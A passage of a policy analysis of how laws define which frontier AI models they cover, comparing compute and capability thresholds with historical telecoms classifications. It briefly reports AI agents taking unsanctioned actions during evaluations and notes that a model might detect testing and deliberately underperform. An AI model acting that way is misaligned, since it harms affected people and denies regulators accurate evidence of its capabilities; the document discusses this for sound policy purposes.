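A law with a threshold set at a loss of 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own index. The gaps on that index are large enough that a somewhat different one would probably show them too. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, though it does not measure how much the model gained from them. Neither measure counts the computation a model uses while answering. Pachocki's essay acknowledges that reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

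Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift its measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. His third is that a limit on loss would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Even honest figures from different companies are hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own private code. A regulator could supply a common test text and keep it secret so that nobody trained on it. The regulator would have to measure loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. That would make the figures comparable but would not answer the first objection. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

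### Problems with a legal test of capability

The most obvious disadvantage of capability tests is that they come late. A developer can forecast loss and measure it after pretraining, but the Forum's definition and the one-year-behind test need results from a working model. By then the developer has made most of its decisions about training. Testing can also cause harm. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed 19 cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. If the duty to take precautions began only with a high score, it would not cover the tests that produced the score. A law could instead cover any model that its developer expects to reach the score, though companies and the regulator might then disagree about the companies' forecasts.

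The choice of benchmarks can change the result too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Astra trailed Fable on software engineering. Any sensible test would cover both models, but the mix of mathematics and programming questions could decide whether the law applied to a model near the cut-off. A company cannot tell from the phrase "a range of" benchmarks which mix to use.

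General benchmarks may also miss a model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in others. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out such models, and suggest that a law could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks. The biology firm's model might then qualify through a test of biological knowledge, but someone would have to test it first.

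Scores also depend on the tester's skill and budget. A model may fail a task at the first attempt and succeed with better instructions, extra software or a hundred more tries. This makes capability thresholds harder to apply than the US limit on lead in children's products, to which Bommasani and colleagues compare them, because a laboratory can check for lead by analysing a sample. A law would need to specify the test conditions. If developers alone ran the tests, the law would also give them a reason to test less thoroughly, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

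Outside evaluators can help, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety. Even with access to a company, evaluators may not be able to settle every question. The evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which is one of the things Kaplan wants to measure. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a company challenging a legal classification would probably ask to see the evidence behind it, and so would its competitors.

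A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. High scores are therefore stronger evidence than low ones. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can, while one that fails may be unable or may be underperforming. A law can allow for this by covering models that score high without automatically exempting those that score low. The EU's rebuttal procedure faces a problem if a developer relies on low scores, since they may understate what the model can do. Perplexity is probably less affected, because it measures how well a raw model predicts text, before later training teaches it to carry out tasks.

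Finally, the comparison group changes over time. Suppose the best model of a year ago scored 148. If the best model now scores 166, the Forum's definition covers every model that scores above 148. If the best now scores 149, hardly any model qualifies. Brundage and colleagues point out this effect in time-based thresholds. A slowdown in progress would reduce the number of companies with duties without making the existing models safer, though it might be a reason for fewer duties if it meant that risks had stopped growing.

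### Three models under five tests

Three hypothetical models show how the tests differ. A company that has $8 billion in annual revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI research makes the first two, one large and one small. It trained the small model on the large one's outputs and left out most material on computer security. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $90 million in AI spending makes the third.

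| | Large model | Small derived model | Start-up's mid-sized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| General capability index | 158 | 152 | 144 |
| Hacking tasks solved | 50% | 20% | 45% |

Suppose also that the best model in the world scores 160 on the index and solves 55% of the hacking tasks. The best model that has been widely deployed for at least a year scores 148 and solves 35%. The small model's compute total includes the compute its developer used to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the large model.

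| Test | Large model | Small derived model | Start-up's mid-sized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not presumed, but the Commission could add it | Presumed, but the start-up could contest it |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model, full duties | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Entity-based: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered through the company | Covered through the company | Outside |
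| General index, one year behind | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Hacking assessment, compared as in the Forum's definition | Covered | Outside | Covered |

Every test covers the large model, but no test covers all three models. California's threshold leaves out both smaller models, although the company's general risk plan would still apply because of the large one. The entity-based test and the general index give the same results here only because of the numbers chosen. A start-up with unusually good training methods could score 150 while spending far less than $1 billion.

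The two capability tests give conflicting results for both smaller models. The small model is a good general assistant but poor at hacking, and the start-up's model is the reverse. If a law is meant to prevent cyberattacks, the hacking assessment is the better test. The Forum's wording leaves it unclear whether one such assessment would be enough. Under the EU rules, the start-up could point out that its model is 16 points behind the leader on the general index, and the Commission could reply that the model solves almost as many hacking tasks as the leader.

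The start-up's result also depends on test conditions. If the tester lets the start-up's model attempt each question ten times and its index score rises from 144 to 150, it passes the one-year-behind test as well, even though neither its training compute nor the company has changed.

A year later, the model that now leads with 160 points and 55% will have been widely deployed for twelve months, assuming its developer has released it by now. None of the three models beats it on either measure, so none will meet either capability test, even if millions of people still use them. The large model will still be a frontier model in California. Legislators could keep a model in the class once it has qualified, but the class would then grow every year, as it does under a fixed compute threshold.

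## What the cases have in common and where the comparison with AI fails

Laws that classify AI models by training compute or capability are too new for anyone to know how long their definitions will last, but communications law has a much longer record. The table lists seven definitions or exemptions that stopped fitting an important service, plus the draft EU AI Act, which legislators repaired before they passed it. The last column gives the number of years from the original text to the repair.

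| Text | What it attached to | What broke it | Who repaired it, and how | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Computer I (1971) | What a computer inside the service did | Services and terminals that mixed communications with data processing | The FCC limited common-carrier rules to plain transmission (1980) | 9 |
| US, Telecommunications Act (1996) | Whether a company offered transmission or a capability for using information | Cable broadband, which combined the two | The FCC kept changing the class until a court chose one (2025) | 29 |
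| EU, television directive (1989) | Sending programmes to the public, but not on individual demand | Video on demand | Legislators added a lighter tier (2007) | 18 |
| EU, audiovisual directive (2007) | Resemblance to television, and editorial responsibility | Video-sharing platforms | Legislators added a category (2018) | 11 |
| EU, telecoms framework (2002) | Carrying signals | Webmail, messaging apps and internet calls | Legislators added a category based on what people use a service for (2018) | 16 |
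| Canada, exemption order (1999) | Delivery over the internet | Streaming services | Parliament added a class, and the regulator repealed the exemption (2023) | 24 |
| Australia, Broadcasting Services Act (1992) | Delivering programmes, but not on demand | Subscription streaming | Parliament passed a separate law with a subscriber threshold (2025) | 33 |
| EU, draft AI Act (2021) | A system's intended purpose | General-purpose models | Legislators added a second regime (agreed in 2023) | Under 3 |

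The median for the seven communications cases is 18 years. This overstates how slow the authorities were, because a definition can work well for years before a difficult service appears. But the delays were long even after such a service appeared. Seven years passed between the Belgian regulator's first request to Skype and the EU's new definition, and thirteen between Netflix's launch in Canada and the Online Streaming Act.

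The table also leaves out definitions that nobody had to repair. One is the definition of a communications *network*, from the same 2002 directive as the EU's failed definition of a communications *service*. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that the network definition has accommodated many new technologies since then. It describes a function, conveying signals by electromagnetic means, and doesn't depend on who sells what to whom. The service definition named no technology either, but it assumed that the seller of a call also carried it.

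Meyers and colleagues find a similar hidden assumption in the AI Act, which expects a model to pass from its developer to a company that builds a system, and then to whoever uses the system. Many models now reach customers through hosting platforms. Microsoft's catalogue alone had more than 1,700 in 2025. Such a platform is not clearly a "distributor", because the Act mostly uses that word for AI systems, and treating it as the models' provider would give it duties that only a developer can meet. YouTube caused the same difficulty by distributing videos it had not chosen. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the project behind the paper.)

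### Two categories, and products that belong to both

When a law has only two categories, companies soon sell something that fits both. Computer I needed a hybrid class from the start, and by the second Computer Inquiry, Tamm wrote, judging hybrid services one at a time had become "practically impossible". The European Commission now calls ChatGPT a hybrid service.

Yet Computer II also had two categories, and Cannon reports that some people call the Inquiries "wildly successful". The FCC had decided in advance that a single enhancement took a mixed service out of the common-carrier rules. The appeals court accepted this rule even if some enhanced services were really common carriage, because the FCC could not feasibly identify them. But Judge Tamm called that approval "a very narrow one" and based it partly on the FCC's other safeguards.

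In 2005 the FCC dropped one of those safeguards, the duty to sell transmission separately. Susan Crawford calls the history of the distinction a "strange story of subversion" in a post on Public Knowledge's website. The FCC had created the unregulated class to protect young computing companies from telephone companies, but the telephone companies ended up in it too. The classification had hardly changed, but it had worked while the FCC still regulated the lines that unregulated services needed, and it became much more contentious afterwards.

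The AI Act avoids part of this problem because both of its regimes can apply to one product, such as a high-risk system that a company builds on a general-purpose model. Meyers and colleagues still expect hard cases. It may be unclear whether a model is still general-purpose after a company trains it further for one kind of task. AI agents are also hard cases because their tasks change and much of the risk depends on how people deploy them.

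### Comparisons, and definitions that cover almost everything

The EU's old comparison with television changed as television changed, and tests that compare an AI model with the best current models will change as those models do. EU telecoms law uses a comparison that also changed over time, but it worked well. *Future-Proof Regulation against the Test of Time* (Ibáñez Colomo, 2022) describes how national regulators decide whether a telephone or cable company should have duties such as sharing its network. They define a market by asking which services customers and suppliers treat as substitutes, then check whether any company dominates it. They must also show that competition is unlikely to develop unaided and that ordinary competition law is not enough.

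Access duties on copper lines extended to fibre without a new definition because the two were substitutes. The duties shrank as competition grew. In 2003, the Commission presumed that 18 kinds of market might need regulation, but in 2020 it presumed this of only two.

A moving comparison suited these rules because legislators wanted the duties to end once rivals appeared. It suits AI safety rules less well, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one, unless defences have also improved.

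Canada's definition of broadcasting was so broad that the regulator made the important decisions in the exemption order. The EU's definition of a network is about as broad. It needed no such order, but regulators still had to use market analysis to choose which networks would have the heavier duties. The AI Act's broad definition of an AI system likewise leaves most of the selection to its list of high-risk uses.

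When definitions are broad, it therefore matters who has to justify a change. In EU telecoms, regulators must periodically show that a duty is still necessary. In Canada's 2009 review, the groups that wanted to end the exemption had to show what licensing would achieve, and the exemption continued because they lacked evidence. Both arrangements favoured less regulation, but the European one also produced a fresh analysis of each market.

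### Numbers that age at different speeds

Export controls on supercomputers went out of date because ordinary computers became faster. Compute thresholds for AI have a similar weakness, but some numerical thresholds last longer. EU merger law uses companies' turnover to decide which mergers the Commission reviews, and Meyers and colleagues note that those thresholds are still useful. The Commission cannot examine every merger, so it needs a simple way to select some.

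They think the case for a simple numerical threshold is weaker in AI. Only a few companies develop the largest models, so the EU's AI Office can get to know each of them and rely less on the compute threshold as it gains experience. This argument is persuasive for the EU but less so for the American state laws, which have no second test for smaller models.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative. A user count is technology-neutral and reflects how many people a product could affect, and they consider it easier to measure than compute and harder to manipulate. It works well for harms like misleading medical advice, which does more damage if more people read it. But it would miss a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, or one that helps a single customer attack a power grid.

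### The body with the last word

The FCC reclassified broadband several times under the same statutory words, until *Loper Bright* gave the decision to judges. The Sixth Circuit, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The Ninth Circuit had earlier vacated the FCC's first three Computer III orders, as the FCC recorded in 1990, although the categories of basic and enhanced services survived.

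Legislatures can also overrule a framework they wrote themselves. EU regulators used the market analysis to examine roaming charges, which people paid for using their mobile phones in other member states. They found no company with enough market power to justify price controls. Legislators capped the charges anyway in 2007, and abolished them in a law passed in 2015. Ibáñez Colomo concludes from cases like this that a flexible law lasts only if legislatures stay committed to its principles, and that this commitment matters more than how well they drafted the law's scope.

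That conclusion depends partly on preferring minimal intervention. A traveller with a large phone bill might say that legislators corrected a framework that gave a bad result. Wording can also matter a great deal, as it did when the same judges applied one definition to Gmail and SkypeOut and reached opposite results.

The AI Act gives the European Commission much of the power to keep the law current. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) assesses eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for adaptability. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, and six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews easier to avoid. Schrepel proposes letting national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a measurable threshold is passed.

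Schrepel also expects changes to a law's core definitions to take years, though legislators can move faster when they want to. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it became law the following July. But it mostly postponed or softened duties, and companies had asked for relief. A proposal to cover more models might take much longer.

### A study of neutrality in the AI Act

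European officials have long treated technology neutrality as a way to make laws last, and the AI Act let researchers examine that belief outside telecoms. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*), Ojanen (2025) analysed nine policy documents that mention neutrality or future-proofing. Five came from EU institutions or processes they ran, including the draft and final versions of the Act. The other four came from a joint group of three national governments, a think tank, a group of industry associations and a coalition of civil society organisations.

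Ojanen compared how the documents used the idea of neutrality, then considered how it affected the Act's definition of AI, its treatment of risk and its enforcement. Each party invoked neutrality for its own ends. The Commission cited it to support a broad definition of AI. France, Germany and Italy cited it to oppose special rules for general-purpose models, arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. Industry groups made much the same argument.

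The article identifies three differences between AI and telecommunications. One is that telephone networks have a clear purpose, to let people communicate, whereas AI can reshape the activity it is used for, such as teaching or sentencing. Rules on AI therefore involve more political choices about fairness and power. This contrast is weaker for broadcasting. Legislators regulated television partly because of its influence on elections and children, and they had to make political choices about both.

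Another difference is that a model's size and design affect how dangerous it is. Larger models can develop abilities that nobody programmed or expected. A faster telephone line makes new services possible, but someone still has to invent them. This is probably the most important of the three differences for anyone drafting a definition, because it is a reason to look at the model itself as well as its uses.

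Ojanen also argues that AI can lock in social patterns. Machine learning extrapolates from past data, so a hiring system trained on biased decisions may repeat that bias across a whole economy. Telephone monopolies also locked customers in, but mainly by making it hard to switch suppliers.

Ojanen concludes that the Act's departures from neutrality, especially its rules for general-purpose models, made it more future-proof by widening its scope. Without those rules, the Act would have been organised around intended purposes and badly out of date from the start. On this view, the test of a provision is whether it widens or narrows the law's coverage as technology changes.

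The documents are good evidence of what people argued, but they cannot show how long the Act will last, since it had been in force for only about a year when the article appeared. The conclusion also combines the category for general-purpose models with the compute threshold, though legislators could have added either without the other. The category accounts for most of the wider scope. Meyers and colleagues criticise the threshold, partly because it can miss small models derived from large ones. Both papers can be right, since a law can single out general-purpose models without relying on compute.

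Another article in the same journal, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), objects to the category as "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". That objection has some force for an ordinary general-purpose model with harmless uses, but less for one whose dangerous uses nobody can list in advance.

### What the telephone industry can teach about AI companies

Some lessons drawn from telecoms have little to do with definitions. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary for the thirtieth anniversary of the Telecommunications Act, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to specify the technology, so they should oversee how its owners behave. In 1996 Congress focused on companies that controlled access to customers, and the FCC took more than 100 actions to carry out the law. AI has comparable chokepoints in chips, cloud computing,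 models and the applications people use.

Brookings proposes an expert agency that would first require fair access to essential inputs such as computing power and models, subject to security and safety protections. The agency would then turn to safety evaluations, audits and consumer protection. Access comes first because, in Brookings' view, nobody can audit systems they cannot see or test.

The 1996 Act is mixed evidence for this plan. Brookings acknowledges that large companies kept growing and that much of the industry consolidated again. The commentary does not discuss the Act's two service definitions, which caused decades of dispute even though Congress had avoided naming particular networks. An agency that oversees conduct also needs a definition, since someone has to decide which companies are dominant and which inputs are essential. The EU's market analysis is a tested way to decide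 this, but it identifies companies by their market power, so it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The order of the two steps is also questionable for the most dangerous models. An inspector can examine a model without giving competitors access to it, and wider access could make misuse easier. Brookings' safety exception might solve this, but the agency would then have to assess a model's safety before deciding who could use it.

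*Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence's essay for a 2024 symposium in the *Network Law Review*, makes a more cautious comparison. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, calls telecoms "a highly imperfect analogy" but finds real similarities. Building a network or training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs relatively little. Both industries also depend on innovation at several layers.

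The essay's best evidence concerns competition. AT&T once controlled local telephone service and used it to keep rivals out of the equipment market. In 1982, its local companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer. By 1986, after the break-up, that share had fallen to 58%. Lawrence infers that a few large model developers could similarly hold back companies that build applications, and that standard interfaces might help prevent this.

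The essay's lesson about security is less convincing. US mobile operators answer thousands of police requests a day, which Lawrence takes as a sign that a market with many providers can still be secure. But an operator keeps control of its network while customers use it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), other people can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or shut off their copies. Lawrence recognises that people could modify such models and that the telephone rules would not transfer directly.

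Lawrence also notes that telephone networks passively carry what people send, while AI models produce content themselves. AI also changes faster. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, whereas telephone companies upgrade their network technology once or twice a decade. An 18-year repair could therefore miss two or three generations of network technology, but many more generations of AI models.

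### When waiting is safe

Canada waited almost 24 years before ending its exemption for online video. The main loss was money that streaming companies might have paid towards Canadian programmes. Parliament could still regulate those companies later, because they were still operating and their revenue was easy to find. Even so, the government's retreat in 2026 showed how hard it can be to impose duties on an industry that is used to having none.

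However, communications regulators did not always wait. The FCC made companies like Vonage connect emergency calls even though it had not yet classified their service. A caller who cannot reach an ambulance may die, and no later rule can undo that. The history of telecoms therefore supports patience about harms that build up slowly much more than it does about sudden, irreversible ones.

Many uses of AI resemble online video in this respect. If a film recommendation system turns out to favour certain studios, a regulator can study the figures and order a change. The catastrophic risks in the US state laws are different because the harm could come all at once, so a legislature that waits for proof of such a risk may not get it until the harm has happened.

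Whether a rule is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the harm it targets. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year and would prevent half of the incidents it targets. If each incident does $1 billion in damage, the rule pays for itself only if such incidents would otherwise happen at least once every five years. If each does $100 billion in damage, once every 500 years is enough, but nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare events from past experience. The result also depends on how well the rule works. If it prevented only one in a hundred of the larger incidents, they would have to happen at least once every ten years to justify the cost.

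Early rules can also do permanent damage. Regulators' figures don't count the companies that never start or the medical discoveries that come five years late. US policymakers left computing largely unregulated from the 1960s, and few people now would wish they had licensed software companies. This is a good argument against heavy duties for every AI developer, but a weaker one against asking the developers of the most capable models to report what they find.

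Reports matter because waiting is useful only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. The CRTC had figures on television viewing, advertising and internet access when it chose to exempt online video. The AI Act gives the EU less information about models below the systemic-risk class. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of these models have no duty under the Act to report serious incidents, even if someone dies after another company builds the model into its product. If that product is not high-risk, the only reporting duty is the product provider's, under general market surveillance rules.
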